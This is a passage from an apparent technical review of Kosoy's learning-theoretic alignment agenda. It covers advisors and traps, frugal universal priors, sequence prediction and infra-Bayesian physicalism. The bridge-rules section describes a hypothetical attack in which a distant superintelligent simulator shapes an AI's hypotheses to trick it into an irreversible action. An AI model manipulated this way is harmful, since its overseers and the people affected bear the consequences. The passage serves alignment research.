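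The assumptions about the advisor are at least as demanding. Delegating must have no side effects, so the advisor's action has to change the world exactly as the agent's would have. The advisor's behaviour must depend only on the current state, so a supervisor who becomes tired or starts trusting the AI too much fits the model only if the state includes these changes. The advisor must also be safe in every state, including unfamiliar ones that the AI has created.

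One commenter on the 2018 essay asked why anyone should expect such an advisor to exist. Kosoy agreed that a person who acts sensibly alone might not do so when taking over from the AI, because they couldn't see the AI's earlier reasoning. She suggested that the advisor keep a diary explaining their reasoning, which the AI would learn to maintain too. The commenter objected that the AI might be carrying out a plan to build a nuclear reactor, and the advisor might not understand reactors. The AI could write the plan in the diary first, but the commenter thought this amounted to requiring the AI to be transparent. Kosoy replied that the transparency would follow from the learning setup, without a separate technique, because the advisor wouldn't build a reactor without first reading an explanation of it, so neither would the AI. She has not turned this informal idea into a theorem.

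Plaut and colleagues have since relaxed some of the mathematical limits by proving a regret bound for worlds with infinitely many states, in which an agent may never see the same situation twice. Their agent asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations and assumes the advice roughly applies to similar ones. Its average regret and the share of rounds in which it asks for help both approach zero. However, they measure regret against the mentor's performance, whereas Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible performance with a mediocre advisor. Plaut's agent may also learn very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, regret over T rounds grows as T<sup>(2n+1)/(2n+2)</sup>. Halving the average regret takes 16 times as many rounds if n is 1, and about four million times as many if n is 10.

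A low average risk per round can add up to a high total risk. An agent with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in each round has only a 37% chance of avoiding one for 1,000 rounds. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore require the agent's total chance of catastrophe to approach the mentor's. They prove that this is impossible in general unless the agent keeps asking for help at a constant rate, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. It becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in a world without catastrophes.

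### Decisions that happen once

Advice is of little use when nobody understands the decision. This was at the centre of a long argument in the comments on the 2018 essay, about whether asymptotic guarantees suit the decisions of a whole civilisation. (An asymptotic guarantee describes what happens in a limit, such as when an agent's planning horizon becomes very long.)

Kosoy had speculated that humanity avoids traps mainly because its world is forgiving. One person or a small group can rarely lead everyone into a trap, so history might resemble a series of episodes, each lasting a human lifetime. A critic replied that people avoid traps by thinking. Nobody can start nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence, and protecting the ozone layer took scientific knowledge that no one could have gained alone in a lifetime. Kosoy answered that learners don't have to try everything. For example,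 an agent that picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs, as in DRL, won't test an action it already knows is bad.

The critic asked what such an agent would do if it thought there was a 5% chance that nuclear war was beneficial. It would start a war with 5% probability every time it picked a hypothesis. If its beliefs didn't change, a war would be more likely than not after 14 picks. Kosoy expected the agent to discard the hypothesis first, but gave no proof. Delegation offers a better answer, because a DRL agent would not start the war while it gave 95% probability to hypotheses under which the advisor would never start one, though this only works if the advisor really does know better.

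The critic proposed accepting that the two buttons are unlearnable and giving up on asymptotic optimality. The agent would have a fixed prior, much like AIXI, and do the best it could on average. The critic thought that asymptotic guarantees could apply to limited tasks but not to steering a civilisation.

Kosoy replied, in part, that her guarantees are asymptotic in the planning horizon, not in elapsed time. Under some standard definitions of optimality, an agent that destroyed everything in its first year would still be optimal if it behaved perfectly from its thousandth year onwards. A bound like the one for DRL includes the full loss from the early disaster.

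She also argued that a Bayesian agent can be paranoid, like an AIXI with a dogmatic prior, and never learn that its fears are groundless. The first scientists to experiment with electricity couldn't have proved that their experiments wouldn't destroy the world, and some optimism has served people well. Finally, she thought it could hardly be a coincidence that intelligence works so well in this universe. The critic answered that evolution had selected a good prior from many, but agreed that the existence of a simple prior that works so well needs explaining.

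Kosoy gives good reasons for wanting a guarantee, but they don't make one possible for the two buttons. A fixed prior doesn't help either, since someone has to choose it and nobody can test it on a decision that happens once. In the same discussion, Kosoy accepted that when the AI can't resolve its uncertainty by testing, it has to rely on what it learned from the advisor, which amounts to human judgement. The guarantee is then only as good as people's judgement about a decision they have never faced.

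The critic's objection is also strong because a civilisation has a particular, finite horizon. Kosoy compared her approach to the study of running time, where researchers begin with growth rates and consider particular problem sizes later. The DRL theorem doesn't address particular horizons, because it leaves the constant C unspecified.

### Agents that run programs before they act

Kosoy later proposed metacognitive agents, which come closer to the critic's view that people avoid traps by thinking. A metacognitive agent can run programs and see their outputs, as well as act in the world. It learns about the results of computations just as an ordinary agent learns about its surroundings.

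Kosoy sketches how this could help with traps. The agent has a prior that is unlearnable but that it can simulate, so given any history, it can compute what the prior predicts next. It uses these simulations to look for a simpler rule, such as a short specification of which actions are safe, and then plans with that rule instead of the full prior. The agent can explore simulated worlds freely because falling into a trap there does no real harm.

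Suppose the two-button panel came with an instruction sheet that was accurate in both worlds. The simulations would show that reading and following the sheet always leads to Heaven, and the agent could learn this before touching a button. Without the sheet, the simulations would show only that each button is good half the time, and the agent would still lose half the value in one of the worlds. Kosoy calls the guarantees she has in mind "opportunistic" because if a useful rule becomes available, the agent uses it from then on. Where such a rule exists, its being simpler would also make planning tractable.

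The sketch assumes that running most programs has no irreversible side effects. This would be false if many of them contained daemons, harmful simulated agents that Kosoy was already worried about in 2018.

Logical induction, the market-based method that Kosoy's early work generalised, also assigns probabilities to the results of computations. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* explains why it isn't enough for her purposes.

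| | Logical induction | Kosoy's aim for metacognitive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of success | Good beliefs | Achieving goals in the world |
| Speed of learning | No useful rate | A practical amount of data |
| Source of evidence | A fixed sequence of theorems | Programs that the agent chooses to run |
| Computing cost | Not considered | Low enough for a real computer |
| Effect on later learning | None | The agent improves its own learning process |

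No agent can know the output of every program, so Kosoy also needs a standard for measuring regret that takes this into account. Comparing the agent with one that already knew every output would be too demanding, since matching it would require something like AIXI, while comparing it with one that ignored its ability to run programs would be too easy. She wants a standard in between that rewards the agent for learning about computations without requiring it to know them all.

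Research on how to learn automata (simple machines with a finite number of states) is a possible starting point. Algorithms can identify an unknown automaton after a polynomial number of queries if they can run it on chosen inputs and get a counterexample whenever they guess wrong. Kosoy suggests that an agent could find counterexamples by testing its guesses on a sample of programs. Whether it could plan this way is an open question.

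Kosoy hopes that work on metacognitive agents, one of CORAL's current priorities, will explain how an agent can navigate traps. She has formally defined an agent that uses what it learns to improve its later learning, but her account of how metacognition deals with traps is still an informal sketch without a regret bound.

### Expanding the safety envelope

Kosoy also proposes that the agent start with some actions it knows to be safe and use them to discover others. For example, a robot on a frozen lake might know that the ice is thick near the shore and be able to measure the thickness one metre ahead. Each safe step lets it check the next, so it could explore much of the lake without risking falling through the ice.

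A guarantee would measure the robot's regret against the best policy that uses only actions the robot could discover to be safe. If there was treasure on a patch of thick ice surrounded by thin ice, leaving it there would not add to the robot's regret. The proposal doesn't help with the two buttons, because neither is known to be safe and there is nothing else to try.

Kosoy had suggested something similar in 2018, with a series of increasingly powerful learners instead of a single agent. Each would rarely fall into traps if the earlier ones had explored enough. She worried that this might be little more than assuming the world is learnable.

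The 2023 proposal has a related difficulty. An agent with a rich set of hypotheses can almost never be certain that a new action is safe. The robot's sensor might be faulty, or the ice might be weak for some reason other than thickness. If the agent may take small risks, Kosoy expects that guaranteeing any kind of optimality will probably be intractable again. She hopes for a more modest guarantee that applies once the agent's beliefs come close to a simpler set of hypotheses, in which it can discover safe actions step by step. This idea is also informal, and it needs a way to recognise when the agent has reached that point before it makes a fatal mistake.

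## Is there a simplicity-based prior that a real computer could use?

Even in a world without traps, an agent needs hypotheses that it can afford to compute with. The Solomonoff prior favours simple hypotheses, but no computer can use it, so the agenda needs a replacement. Kosoy calls it a "frugal universal prior", and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* sets four conditions for it:

1. It gives more weight to hypotheses that are simpler to describe.
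2. It is rich enough to include sophisticated models of the real world.
3. For each hypothesis, a computer can find a nearly optimal policy in a feasible time, such as a time polynomial in the length of the history and of the hypothesis's description.
4. If the world has no traps, a feasible algorithm can learn with a good regret bound.

Learning probably requires more than planning, since an agent that can plan well under every hypothesis might still take too long to find the right one. Nobody has yet found a prior that meets all four conditions.

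### Why a time limit is not enough

One way to modify the Solomonoff prior is to penalise or exclude slow programs. Schmidhuber's "speed prior", for example, gives less weight to hypotheses that take longer to compute. Such changes usually make the agent computable, but still far too slow to be practical. Even if each program runs for at most a million steps, there are 2<sup>100</sup> candidates that are 100 bits long.

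Cryptography gives a reason to doubt that a cleverer algorithm could avoid trying them one by one. A stream cipher turns a short secret key into a long string of digits that looks random. The program that produces the string is short and fast, so an ideal predictor with the time-limited prior would make at most about as many mistakes as the program has bits. But if the cipher is secure, no feasible predictor can do noticeably better than guessing.

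Secure ciphers of this kind exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers generally assume that one-way functions exist, though a proof would also settle whether P = NP. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) study "Pessiland", a hypothetical world where many problems are hard on average but one-way functions don't exist. They show that a generic algorithm based on Solomonoff's ideas could efficiently solve various learning tasks there.

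### Why small worlds are too poor

Markov decision processes (MDPs) with few states are at the other extreme. In an MDP, the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state. Efficient algorithms can learn and plan in small MDPs without traps, but traps make planning NP-hard.

Realistic worlds have far too many states for priors over small MDPs to be practical. Twenty objects with ten possible positions each have 10<sup>20</sup> joint states, and an agent visiting a billion states per second would need about 3,000 years to see them all. These priors also usually lack any form of Occam's razor. If nineteen lamps each respond to their own switch, a learner that fills in a table state by state has no basis for predicting that the twentieth will do the same.

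### Passwords and sophistication

Richer worlds also bring back the password problem, which arises even without traps and with unlimited computing power. Suppose a terminal has a 20-bit password, and the agent types one bit per round. If all 20 bits are right, the terminal unlocks and gives a reward of 1 per round for as long as the agent leaves it unlocked. Otherwise, the agent has to start again.

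Kosoy first considers a regret bound that is polynomial in the world's Kolmogorov complexity K and its diameter D, and sublinear in the number of rounds T. The diameter is the time needed to get from any state to any other by the best route. One such bound would be D√(KT). With a generous allowance for the rest of the terminal, K might be 100, and D is at most about 40 keystrokes, so regret after 10 million rounds would be at most about 1.3 million.

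No agent can achieve this. There are just over a million passwords, and trying them all takes about 21 million keystrokes. An agent that works through them in order loses about 7.6 million on average in its first 10 million rounds, and no other strategy does better. Larger constants or powers in the bound wouldn't solve the problem, because each extra password bit doubles the search but barely changes K or D.

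Kosoy proposes treating the password as random instead of as something the agent should have known. If the true hypothesis includes the password, the agent is compared with a rival that unlocks the terminal immediately. If the hypothesis includes only the rule that the password is 20 random bits, the rival also has to guess. But if everything were treated as random, the agent could have no regret without learning anything.

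The concept of sophistication offers a way to separate the world's structured information from its random information. A program p with an input y describes the world. The program must halt on every input, and p and y together must be almost as short as the shortest possible description of the world. The world's sophistication is the length of the shortest such p, and it measures the structured information. For the terminal, p contains the rules and y contains the password.

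Kosoy hopes for a regret bound that counts these two amounts separately. To allow for passwords, the bound would have to double with every random bit, while growing only moderately with the structured part. The idea is still informal, and it isn't clear how much longer than the shortest description p and y may be. Alessandro Ronca and Giuseppe De Giacomo avoid the problem in a simpler setting by assuming that an agent acting at random is likely to reach every state. This assumption excludes the terminal, which random typing unlocks only about once in a million attempts. Kosoy considers the assumption too restrictive but a useful starting point.

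### Languages that build large worlds from small parts

A world with an enormous number of states may still have a short description. Twenty objects that don't affect each other need only twenty short descriptions, not a table with 10<sup>20</sup> rows. Kosoy expects that learners could use this kind of structure to get by with exponentially less data and computation. She is looking for a language that builds complicated hypotheses from simple parts and keeps them easy to plan with. AIXI's language of arbitrary programs can build such hypotheses but doesn't keep them easy to plan with. She suspects that limiting the programs' running time fails to solve this problem because time limits have nothing to do with how programs combine.

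One candidate, compositional polytope MDPs, has two ways of combining worlds. It can combine parts that run at their own pace and don't interact, such as a washing machine and a vegetable garden. It can also nest processes by time scale, so that one step of a slow process, such as driving to the next town, contains a whole fast process, such as steering through traffic. This offers a natural way to define instrumental values, the things an agent wants because they help it get something else.

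String machines, a second candidate, start from finite automata. Suppose an automaton reads a message and must check whether the number of 1s is divisible by each of the first ten primes. Ten separate automata can do this with 129 states in total, but a single automaton needs almost 6.5 billion. Many learning algorithms take time that grows with the larger number. *Time complexity for deterministic string machines* (Cataltepe and Kosoy, 2024) develops a language meant to reflect the shorter description.

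A string machine is a diagram of boxes joined by wires. Each box reads an input and constructs an output, which may itself be another string machine. The forum version of *Time complexity for deterministic string machines* explains that the original framework had no general way to limit running time and no natural guarantee against exponentially long outputs. For example, a chain of thirty boxes that each write every symbol twice turns one symbol into more than a billion. The remedy is to give every piece of input and output a number, called its degree. Degrees add up when pieces combine, and a box can't produce an output with a higher degree than its input, so if every symbol has degree 1, no box can write every symbol of its input twice.

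Infra-Bayesian logic, the third candidate, replaces the sets of ordinary logic with infradistributions. In ordinary logic, "is red" corresponds to the set of red things. A statement in infra-Bayesian logic can also specify some probabilities and leave others open, which makes the logic a natural way to describe how a partly understood world changes from one moment to the next.

| Language | What researchers have established | What is missing |
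|---|---|---|
| Compositional polytope MDPs | A computer can find the best policy in time polynomial in the length of the description (stated in the 2023 article without a proof) | Regret bounds, more ways of combining worlds, and an account of how states and actions are represented |
| String machines | Sufficient conditions for polynomial running time, proved for deterministic machines | A clear picture of what restricted versions can express, and algorithms for planning and learning |
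| Infra-Bayesian logic | A full definition of a first-order version, which seems less suited to reinforcement learning | A full definition of the higher-order version, and firm results on running time |

### Learning rules that leave things open

A frugal prior may need partial hypotheses, for the same reasons that led to infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studies how fast an agent can learn the simplest kind, which specifies the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. For example, such a hypothesis could use physics to limit how far a car can move in the next second without predicting what the driver will do. The possible outcomes may be much easier to learn than their exact probabilities.

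In each round, the learner sees a situation x, names a set α of possible outcomes and then sees the actual outcome y. If h*(x) is the set of outcomes that the true rule allows, the learner succeeds when

$$y\in\alpha\subseteq h^*(x)$$

The learner's set must therefore include what happened, but nothing that the rule excludes. Without the second requirement, the learner could succeed every time by including every possible outcome.

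Suppose there are many numbered lamps. One can only flash green, while the others can flash red or green at any time. Before a lamp flashes, the learner has to say which colours are possible. With ten lamps, the learner can assume each lamp is the special one until that lamp flashes red, so it makes at most nine mistakes.

With an unlimited supply of lamps, this method could fail in every round, because each new lamp might flash red. Always allowing for both colours could also fail in every round if the special lamp keeps coming back. A better method is to allow for both colours until a lamp has flashed green 100 times and never red. Over 10,000 rounds, this makes at most 100 mistakes on the special lamp. It also makes at most 100 mistakes on the other lamps, because each of those mistakes comes after 100 green flashes from the same lamp.

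Kosoy proves that, for every class of rules with a finite number of possible outcomes, the lowest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee over N rounds stays constant, grows as √N or grows as N, ignoring logarithmic factors. Growth is linear, for example, if each lamp has its own fixed colour and every round brings a new lamp. Ordinary online learning, where each hypothesis gives a single answer, has only the constant and linear cases. The √N case also appears in "apple tasting", where the learner can find out whether an apple is good only by biting it. Kosoy proves that every apple-tasting problem has an equivalent in her setting with the same number of mistakes.

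These theorems are a step towards a frugal prior because they show which classes of partial rules an agent can learn from a reasonable amount of data. They don't provide a computationally efficient way to learn them. They also assume that one of the rules is true, and Kosoy's early attempts suggest that the classical methods for dropping this assumption don't work here.

### Predicting sequences from their repetitions

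Three papers from 2026 are the first major results in compositional learning theory, Kosoy's name for the search for learners that exploit this kind of structure. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy 2026) presents an algorithm that predicts many kinds of sequence almost perfectly in the long run. It is fast, unlike Solomonoff's method, and has a proved limit on its mistakes, which deep learning lacks.

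The algorithm measures simplicity by repetition. It uses LZ77, a standard compression method that cuts a sequence into pieces, each either a new symbol or the longest available copy of something earlier. The complexity m is the number of pieces. For example, "abcabcabc..." has four pieces however long it continues, because everything after the first "abc" is one long copy that overlaps itself.

The algorithm predicts the next symbol by majority vote among the earlier places from which the current piece could have been copied. Suppose the piece so far is "ca", which has appeared eight times before, followed five times by "t" and three times by "r". The algorithm predicts "t". If the next symbol is "r" instead, only the three places where "r" followed remain candidates. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining candidates, so a sequence of n symbols in m pieces causes at most m(1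 + log<sub>2</sub> n) mistakes. For a million symbols in 50 pieces, this limit is about 1,050 mistakes, or roughly one per thousand symbols. The algorithm also needs little memory because it works directly on the compressed sequence.

Repetition captures much less than Kolmogorov complexity does. For example, a short program can print the digits of π, but the digits have no known repetitive pattern for the algorithm to use. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) extends the approach to sequences in which evenly spaced symbols repeat an earlier pattern, even if the symbols between them don't. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026) considers a narrower class of sequences, which programs build in layers by interleaving shorter ones. For example, interleaving "aaa" and "bcd" gives "abacad".

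| Paper | What makes a sequence simple | Limit on mistakes | Limit on memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Few copied pieces | Order of m log n | Order of m log n |
| II (broadest measure) | Few equations between evenly spaced parts | Order of m log n | No useful limit |
| III | A narrow layered program | Order of m, times logarithmic factors | Order of m, times logarithmic factors |

Here m is the complexity by each paper's own measure, and the table treats the alphabet and the permitted kinds of interleaving as fixed. The broadest measure has no useful memory guarantee, and it is an open problem whether this trade-off between breadth and memory is unavoidable. For *Stringological sequence prediction III*, Kosoy supplied the algorithms and proof sketches, and AI models, mainly Claude Fable 5, filled in details that she then reviewed.

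In her forum post on *Stringological sequence prediction I*, Kosoy calls the gap between theory and practical algorithms the most serious criticism of the agenda. The agenda's earlier models were either very simple, like the slot machine, or infeasible, like AIXI. The new algorithms narrow the gap, but they only predict. They receive every symbol regardless of their predictions, so they never have to search for a password, and their predictions don't affect what comes next. The theorems also cover only deterministic sequences. Kosoy says she has concrete leads for extending them to random processes and to agents that pursue rewards.

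### Has deep learning already found the prior?

Kosoy thinks it plausible that neural networks already learn with something like a frugal universal prior. If so, a theory of which patterns they learn most easily would also describe that prior. Cataltepe and Kosoy make the related argument that if a network approximates learning with automata, it must use a compact description of them, because it is far too small to represent exponentially many states. One reviewer of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggested drawing on singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how networks generalise.

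Kosoy nevertheless gives deep learning theory a lower priority, because many academics already work on it and a breakthrough might make AI much more capable. She acknowledges that the concern about capabilities may apply to other parts of the agenda. It clearly applies to compositional learning theory, which she hopes might lead to a practical way of building AI without deep learning. Less ambitiously, her complexity measures might describe how neural networks generalise. Researchers could test this by checking whether networks need less data to learn sequences that are simple by those measures.

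## How does infra-Bayesian physicalism place an agent inside the world?

A simplicity prior would mislead an agent if it measured the simplicity of the wrong thing, even if a computer could use the prior. This problem is called Cartesian privilege. The equations of physics describe particles or fields, not the pixels of a camera image, so AIXI could use them only with added "bridge rules". These specify where in the universe the agent's camera and motors are, and how to translate between their physical states and the agent's observations and actions.

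Kosoy calls an agent "Cartesian" if it models the world only through its own inputs and outputs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute named the problem of removing this boundary between agent and world "naturalized induction". Kosoy and Appel proposed infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP) as a solution in 2021. Kosoy has since renamed it Formal Computational Realism, but the older name is still common.

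### The trouble with bridge rules

Bridge rules would add little to the loss of an ideal Solomonoff predictor. Each bit of description adds at most one bit of log loss, so a kilobyte of bridge rules would add at most about 8,000 bits in total, which is less data than a robot's camera supplies in a single image. Kosoy and Appel argue, however, that practical learners can need far more data than this, as the password problem shows. They also suspect that the bridge rules are longer than the laws of physics. If so, an agent built on Occam's razor would need a hypothesis that consists mostly of bridge rules rather than simple laws.

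Kosoy gave Filan an example of the problem. Someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, and every pixel goes black. The AI might consider the hypothesis that physics works normally until all the pixels are black, and that a constant of nature then changes. "All the pixels are black" is a very short description in terms of observations. If the exception took 20 extra bits to describe, the hypothesis would start with about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics, and nothing the AI saw before the towel landed would count against it. But a physicist would dismiss the hypothesis at once, because it takes a very long description to pick out one particular camera in terms of particles.

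A Cartesian agent also can't reason about where it came from, because its hypotheses begin with its first observation. People often use theories about their own origin. Evolution helps explain why humans exist, and it also predicts that heavy antibiotic use will produce resistant bacteria.

The most alarming fault of bridge rules is that they could help the distant simulators that Kosoy worried about in 2018. A superintelligence in a hypothetical universe could simulate the surroundings of an AI on Earth and display the results somewhere very easy to specify, so that the bridge rules for the simulation are much shorter than those for the real world. If they are 500 bits shorter and the two hypotheses are otherwise equally complex, the AI will consider the simulation 2<sup>500</sup> times as likely. Both hypotheses fit everything the AI has seen, so evidence can't correct the mistake. The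 simulator could then make the simulation depart from reality at a chosen moment, to get the AI to do something irreversible that the simulator wants.

Such an attack would work only if the AI could predict the simulator's motives in some detail. Nobody has shown that a real system would reason this way, but the attack would be hard to prevent if one did. One possible safeguard is for the agent to act only when all its plausible hypotheses agree. For that to stop this attack, however, the agent would have to count the real world as plausible despite giving it a probability of about 2<sup>−500</sup>.

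### Beliefs about physics and computation

A physicalist hypothesis consists of a set Φ of possible physical histories of the universe and a joint belief Θ about physics and computation. It does not describe the world in terms of actions and observations. Each hypothesis can have its own Φ, so one might describe particles and another fields.

The computational part of the belief concerns a set Γ of "computational universes", each of which assigns an output to every program under consideration. In one, the program that multiplies 7 by 9 outputs 63, while in another it outputs 42. Only one computational universe is correct, but an agent with limited computing power can't tell which. The universes even assign outputs to programs that never finish. Kosoy explained to Filan that this is harmless because the agent will never have evidence about those outputs.

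Formally, Θ is a closed, convex set of distributions over pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x is a physical history. The probabilities in a distribution may add up to less than 1. If Θ contains a distribution, it also contains every version of it with some or all of its probabilities lowered. At least one distribution in Θ must have probabilities that add up to exactly 1.

A useful hypothesis links the two parts. For example, someone who types a long multiplication into a calculator may not know the answer, but they know the screen will show it.

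### The bridge transform

The bridge transform uses these links to determine which facts about computations the physical universe realises. Roughly, the universe realises a computation if a different output would have made the physical world different. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) uses 7 × 9 as an example. The universe would not realise this computation only if nobody ever worked it out, in their head or on a calculator, or even arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

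The transform adds a third item, α, to each pair. It is the set of computational universes that are compatible with the physical facts. If every member of α gives the same output for a program, the universe realises that program. A distribution θ over triples (y, α, x) belongs to the bridge transform of Θ if it passes two tests:

1. Wherever θ gives a triple some probability, y is a member of α.
2. Take any function s that replaces computational universes with others. Change y to s(y) in every triple, delete the triples where s(y) is not in α, and then drop α from the rest. The result must belong to Θ.

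In symbols, the second test is

$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\Big(\chi_{\{y\in\alpha\}}\,(s\times\mathrm{id})_*\,\theta\Big)\in\Theta\qquad\text{for every } s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$$

where the star stands for moving probability from y to s(y), χ for deleting triples, and pr for dropping α. In other words, one can change the outputs of programs in any way that leaves the physically realised facts alone, and the hypothesis must still allow the result.

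Suppose there is only one program, its output is 0 or 1, and a screen may or may not show it. Then α is {0} or {1} if the universe realises the program, and {0, 1} if it doesn't.

| Hypothesis | Pairs (output, screen) it allows | Can α be {0, 1}? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen shows the output | (0, "0") and (1, "1") | No | Changing the output from 0 to 1 gives (1, "0"), which the hypothesis excludes |
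| The screen is always blank | (0, blank) and (1, blank) | Yes | Changing the output gives another allowed pair |
| The screen is always blank and the output is certainly 0 | (0, blank) | No | Changing the output gives (1, blank), which the hypothesis excludes |

Under the last hypothesis, the program counts as realised even though the screen is blank, as before, because the agent is already certain of the program's output.

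Ordinary probabilities don't solve this problem. Suppose the agent gives each output a probability of exactly 50% and the screen is blank. If θ gave some probability to "the output is 1 and the universe doesn't realise the program", the second test would allow that probability to move to output 0. Output 0 would then have more than 50%, which the hypothesis excludes. The universe must therefore realise the program in any distribution that adds up to 1, so for a Bayesian, more or less every program is always running. Asking whether the universe runs a program makes sense only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output, which is why the theory needs infra-Bayesianism.

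Many real cases lie between a perfect copy and a blank screen. Suppose a lamp lights with probability 0.9 if the program's output is 0 and with probability 0.3 if it is 1. The two distributions overlap by 0.3 on "lit" and 0.1 on "unlit", for a total of 0.4. Kosoy and Appel prove that this total overlap is the highest probability that an agent completely uncertain about the output can give to the universe not realising the program.

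The transform never rules out that a program is running. With the blank screen, α could also be {0} or {1}, because a closer look at the world might reveal a hidden device that runs the program. This leads to the monotonicity principle, a restriction on what the original physicalist agents can want.

Kosoy and Appel say that the interpretation above didn't lead them to this definition, and that most of its justification comes from its mathematical properties. Gergely Szűcs, who later applied the theory to quantum mechanics, thought that testing every possible function s was not fully principled. Ogren suggests listing the properties a bridge transform should have and proving that only one definition satisfies them, but nobody has done this yet.

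### Finding the agent

To find itself in a hypothesis, a physicalist agent looks for its own program. The program takes a history of actions and observations as input and outputs the next action. The agent can know its own code through quining, a standard technique that lets a program obtain a copy of itself.

Suppose the agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It considers its own program with "red room" as the input and imagines two possible outputs, "raise the left hand" and "raise the right hand". If the physical world would differ between these cases, the universe runs the agent's program on that input. Infra-Bayesian physicalism defines seeing a red room in this way, so it needs no separate bridge rule.

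It doesn't matter how many copies of the agent see the room. Kosoy defended this to Filan by saying she sees no clear line between one copy and two. An AI running on two servers in different rooms may seem like two copies, but the servers could also stand side by side, or a single computer could calculate every byte twice to catch errors. The universe can still run the agent on different inputs, such as a red room and a green room, and in that sense there can be several copies with different experiences.

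The theory also lets an agent treat its own existence as evidence. If a hypothesis implies that the agent doesn't exist, the agent's choices make no difference under it, so the agent can ignore it. Hypotheses that make its existence likely have more influence on what it does. But a hypothesis on which copies of the agent have almost every possible experience usually has little influence, because much the same things happen whatever the agent chooses.

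The towel is no longer a problem because a law of physics that makes an exception for one camera is very complicated. Simulation attacks remain possible, but the simulator can no longer gain an enormous advantage from short bridge rules. Kosoy and Appel expect that an agent could then protect itself by requiring its plausible hypotheses to agree. These arguments are informal and depend on a simplicity prior over physicalist hypotheses that the 2021 article does not define.

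### Values and policies

A physicalist agent needs values that make sense under every hypothesis, even though each may describe a different kind of physical world. Translating every theory into a standard vocabulary, with terms such as "paperclip", would not solve this problem, because the translation would itself be a bridge rule with the same faults. For example, it would make "if all the paperclips are red, a constant of nature doubles" a fairly simple hypothesis.

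Kosoy and Appel define values in terms of computations. A loss function L assigns a number to each pair (y, α), so loss depends only on the outputs of programs (y) and on which facts about those outputs the universe realises (α). A selfish agent cares about the inputs on which its own program runs. An agent that wants many "gliders" in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that change by simple rules, cares about which histories of the grid the universe computes. Kosoy and Appel suggest treating an agent that wants diamonds similarly, by choosing a theory of physics that defines diamonds.

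This is the agenda's proposed solution to the value ontology problem, because it lets the agent care about things it never observes. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* points out that all physicalist agents have loss functions of the same type, which makes it easy to define when two of them want the same thing. Under this approach, a person simulated in detail also matters as much as one with a biological brain. An AI that cares about people would therefore have a reason not to run a simulation of someone suffering, though it could still use rough methods to predict how the person would react. Ogren warns that this caution might prevent the AI from learning, and suggests that the AI may have to ignore such harm on one trusted computer. That exception would weaken the protection where the AI does its thinking.

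To evaluate a policy π, the agent applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis separately, drops the physical histories, and combines the results using its prior weights ζ. The loss of the policy is

$$L_{\mathrm{pol}}(\pi,\zeta)=\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_\theta[L]$$

where θ ranges over the distributions in the combined belief that are consistent with π. The best policy is the one with the lowest worst-case loss.

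The hypotheses must stay separate until after the transform because mixing them first can destroy information. Suppose one hypothesis implies that a screen shows a program's output and another implies that it shows the opposite. The universe realises the program under either hypothesis. But in an equal mixture of the two, the screen would be equally likely to show 0 or 1 whatever the program's output, so what it shows would no longer depend on the program.

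Defining which possibilities are "consistent with π" is harder. The simplest rule would require the agent's program to follow π on every input. This would make the agent take responsibility for the actions of any copy of it, including one that someone could create with a false memory of the past ten years. An agent that has to allow for such copies can't trust its own memory, so it can't learn.

Kosoy and Appel therefore propose "fair" counterfactuals. The agent's program must follow π only on real histories, those in which the universe ran the program at every earlier step and the program chose the recorded actions. The agent's computer must also have worked correctly. They called this definition tentative because they had only one result in its favour. That result shows that the definition doesn't depend on what a policy does in situations that would require earlier actions the policy never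 takes. A regret bound would have been better evidence, because it would have shown that agents can learn under this definition.

### What the 2021 article proves

The main results are theorems proved in forum posts, and they cover finite sets of programs and histories over a limited time. Besides the result about overlap, Kosoy and Appel prove that:

- dropping α from the bridge transform gives back the original hypothesis;
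- applying the transform again, with the realised facts in place of the physical history, adds nothing new;
- making a hypothesis more precise never adds possibilities to the result;
- if the outputs of some programs determine the output of another, leaving that program out makes no difference;
- a small change in the hypothesis makes only a small change in the result.

The theory also gives the usual answers when there is a clear boundary between agent and environment. A theorem shows that translating an ordinary infra-Bayesian law into a physicalist hypothesis, and a selfish agent's loss function in a similar way, leaves every policy's worst-case loss unchanged. A second version covers an agent that also has a computer to run programs on, as long as those programs don't involve the agent itself.

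These theorems cover only laws in which actions have ordinary causal effects. The two theories can disagree if the predictor in Newcomb's problem simulates the agent. In the physicalist view, a selfish agent experiences what happens in the simulation, so it may count losses there that a Cartesian agent would ignore.

Kosoy and Appel argue that AIXI would need a great deal of data to learn to be a physicalist, even though its prior includes every computable way of assigning probabilities to observations. The physicalist view of the world refers to the agent's own source code, which must be long if the agent is to be highly intelligent by AIXI's standards. So a Cartesian agent such as AIXI would give that view very little initial weight. A physicalist agent would likewise give little weight to the idea that it stands outside physics. The choice of framework therefore matters, but this argument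 doesn't establish which one is better.

The article has been hard for outsiders to assess. One reader who wanted to understand the subject described a "giant wall of math", and another forgot what the symbols meant soon after reading their definitions. Ogren's article is easier to follow because it explains the basics and doesn't assume readers know the 2021 version.

### A test on quantum mechanics

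Kosoy and Appel's hypotheses assume that the universe has a definite physical history, which quantum mechanics doesn't provide. The Born rule of quantum mechanics gives the probability of each result of a single measurement, but it gives no joint probabilities for measurements that exclude one another, such as those of a particle's exact position and exact momentum.

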